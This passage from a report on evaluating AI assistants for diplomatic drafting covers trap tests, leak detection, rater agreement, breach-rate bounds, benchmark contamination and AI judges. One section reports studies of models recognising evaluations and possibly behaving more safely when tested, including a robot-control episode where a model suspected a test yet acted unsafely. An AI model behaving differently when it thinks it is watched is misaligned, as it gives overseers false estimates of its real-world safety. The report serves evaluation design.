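Pozniak and Sania argue that whether a model is "good" at foreign policy in general hardly matters. They recommend dividing the work into small tasks that people can evaluate separately and then recombine. For diplomatic conventions, a ministry could start with pairs of paragraphs that differ in one word or phrase. The model sees each paragraph in a separate conversation and answers a question such as "Does this paragraph approve the report's recommendations?" The answer is yes if the paragraph "endorses" the recommendations and no if it "takes note of" them. The ministry should count a pair as correct only if both answers are right, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%. Some pairs should differ in a word that doesn't affect the answer, to catch a model that treats every edit as important.

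Paired texts test whether the model can apply a norm. To test whether it notices that a norm applies, the ministry needs ordinary requests that contain an unmentioned protocol problem. For example, an official might ask the assistant to update last year's guest list when one of the listed countries has since changed its government, or to merge two drafts when one contains a sentence the other side has rejected. The assistant passes if it handles the problem correctly or raises it before finishing the task.

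Each trap needs a matching harmless note, or a model that warns about everything will get full marks. Suppose one real note in 20 contains a trap, and the assistant catches 90% of the traps but raises a false alarm on 20% of the harmless notes. In 1,000 notes it will correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 190, so fewer than one in five of its warnings will be correct.

Tests with planted secrets need to detect hints, because models leak hints more often than whole facts. The ministry could prepare two sets of notes that differ only in whether government A has privately said it will accept talks "in parallel" or that it never will. The assistant answers B's questions with one set or the other, and a diplomat who sees only the answers guesses which set it used. If the assistant reveals nothing, the diplomat will be right about half the time. Luck alone would produce 28 or more correct guesses out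 of 40 in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests, so that result would be strong evidence of a leak.

In the last part of the test, diplomats from the other side read a mixture of notes written by people and notes drafted with the assistant, without knowing which is which. For each note, they write down what they think it commits the sender to, what they would reply, and whether anything in it is rude or odd. The ministry then compares their answers with what it meant to say. A ministry's own staff are less suited to this because they know the intended meaning and will tend to find it in the text.

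Serving diplomats from a rival government are unlikely to volunteer to read the notes, but retired ones or colleagues from a friendly country with similar customs may. The test must include notes written by people, because diplomats make mistakes too and few ministries know how many. A breach in 2% of the assistant's notes would be alarming if the human rate were 0.2%, but rather good if it were 5%.

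A ministry should also give its readers paid time for this work. Thais and colleagues relied on volunteers, who received acknowledgement rather than pay, and so many dropped out that three of the nine scenarios in their table got no ratings.

### Scoring answers on which experts disagree

For some items, such as a leaked confidence, the law or an instruction settles the answer, and the worst-defect rule applies. But experienced diplomats will disagree about many others, such as whether a refusal is too blunt.

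The human rights pilot shows how badly a simple pass mark can work here. Two raters scored 40 proposed sets of remedies from 1 to 5. When Thais and colleagues turned these scores into passes and fails, the agreement between the raters almost vanished. They measured it with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The raters' kappa was 0.02. Their original scores had a rank correlation of 0.42, so they did agree to some extent about which answers were better.

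This can happen when one rater is much stricter than the other. Suppose one passes 36 of the 40 answers and the other passes only 8, all of which the first also passed. They agree on 12 answers, or 30%. Chance alone would produce 26% agreement, so kappa is about 0.05. Yet the two may have ranked the answers in the same order. A ministry should therefore have its readers discuss a few examples before they start, or have them choose the better of two drafts, which doesn't require a pass mark.

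Disagreement may also mean that an item has several good answers. Reviewers of the pilot pointed out that some scenarios could involve more than one type of failure, so Thais and colleagues reworded the question to ask which was "most" present. The new wording makes scoring easier, but a model still loses the mark if it names a failure that a competent lawyer might have put first.

Alternatively, each reader can accept or reject every answer, and an answer's score is the share of readers who accept it. If 14 of 20 diplomats accept an indirect refusal and 12 accept a direct one, the scores are 0.70 and 0.60. Dividing both by the best available score gives 1 and 0.86, which reflects how close the two answers are. The ministry should calculate separate scores for its own readers and the other side's, since a combined score can hide a refusal that every recipient resents.

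Pozniak and Sania argue that evaluations should reward systems for showing trade-offs and preserving uncertainty. That seems right for items that divide the readers, but on other items it would reward hedging. For example, an assistant would be wrong to offer two opinions on whether police may search an embassy.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an assistant completes 300 independent trials without a breach. If its true breach rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

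$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01.$$

A model that commits no breaches in 300 trials could still have a true breach rate of up to about 1%. For a ministry that sends 5,000 notes a year, that would mean 50 breaches. A single breach in the 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, or nearly 80 notes a year. Lowering it to five notes a year would take about 3,000 trials without a breach, which is too many for diplomats to read but manageable for software that checks verbs and names.

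The figure of 50 assumes that the trials resemble the ministry's ordinary notes. If all 300 trials contain traps but only one real note in 20 does, the limit applies only to the 250 notes a year that contain traps, which means up to two or three breaches. The trials also have to differ in substance. If someone writes 30 traps and uses each one ten times with different country names, the result is closer to 30 trials than 300, and after 30 trials without a breach the true breach rate could still be nearly 10%.

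The result also applies only to the version of the assistant that the ministry tested. A new model or a rewritten system prompt can bring back old mistakes, so the ministry needs to keep enough unused test items to retest after each change.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests (413) or real use (333). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means rating every test transcript as more likely to be a test than any real one. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues explicitly asked the models to tell the two apart, so the results don't show how often models do this unprompted.

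Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test, then carried out the instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of open models. But it also cites evidence that models may behave more safely in tests without mentioning them. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator has declined to give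 an alignment assessment because of the problem of models recognising tests.

Tests with unmentioned traps are particularly vulnerable to a model suspecting that it is being tested. The model then has a reason to look for the trap, so the task no longer measures whether it would notice one in routine work. An exam question about an invented country, such as the State of Hydronia, makes suspicion more likely. Test writers should instead put traps in realistic files, with real countries, dull attachments and the usual spelling mistakes.

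A better check is to run the assistant for a few months on copies of real incoming notes, without sending its drafts, and have officials record any breaches of protocol. If they find one in 50 drafts when the test had found one in 500, the test is too easy or the model has recognised that it was being tested. Either way, the ministry should trust the higher rate.

### Leaked questions and lenient judges

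If test items are public, the answers may be in a model's training data. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and its balanced accuracy on UNBench's votes was 0.675 for votes before that cutoff and 0.528 for later ones. Memorisation is a likely reason, but probably not the only one. New disputes may be harder to predict, and GPT-4o's score for predicting adoption didn't fall. A model may also identify the source of a question. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 correctly guessed that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark.

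A ministry should write its own test questions, keep them off public websites and use a service whose contract forbids training on the ministry's prompts. It can also change the names, dates and verbs in some old questions. If the assistant does much worse on the altered versions, it was probably relying on memory.

Reading thousands of answers is expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. This can work when the difference between answers is broad. In the Nature study, an AI judge found GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China 72.6% of the time, close to the human figure. It is riskier when the difference is a single verb. If the assistant tends to choose "welcomes" over "takes note of", a judge with similar training may well rate "welcomes" higher too. Pozniak and Sania similarly argue that governments relying on the same few models can all fail in the same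 way.

An automatic score can also look more reliable than it is. Thais and colleagues used software to compare the models' remedies with reference answers, and chose the pass mark that best matched their human raters. Agreement with the raters (kappa) was 0.54 on the answers used to choose the mark, but only 0.12 on answers they had left out.

Before trusting an AI judge, the ministry should test it on perhaps 50 drafts in which diplomats have planted a breach, mixed with clean ones. If the judge finds only 10 of the 50 breaches, it catches about a fifth. When it later reports six breaches in the assistant's work, the real number is probably nearer 30, and diplomats will have to read a random sample of the drafts it passed to find out what it missed.
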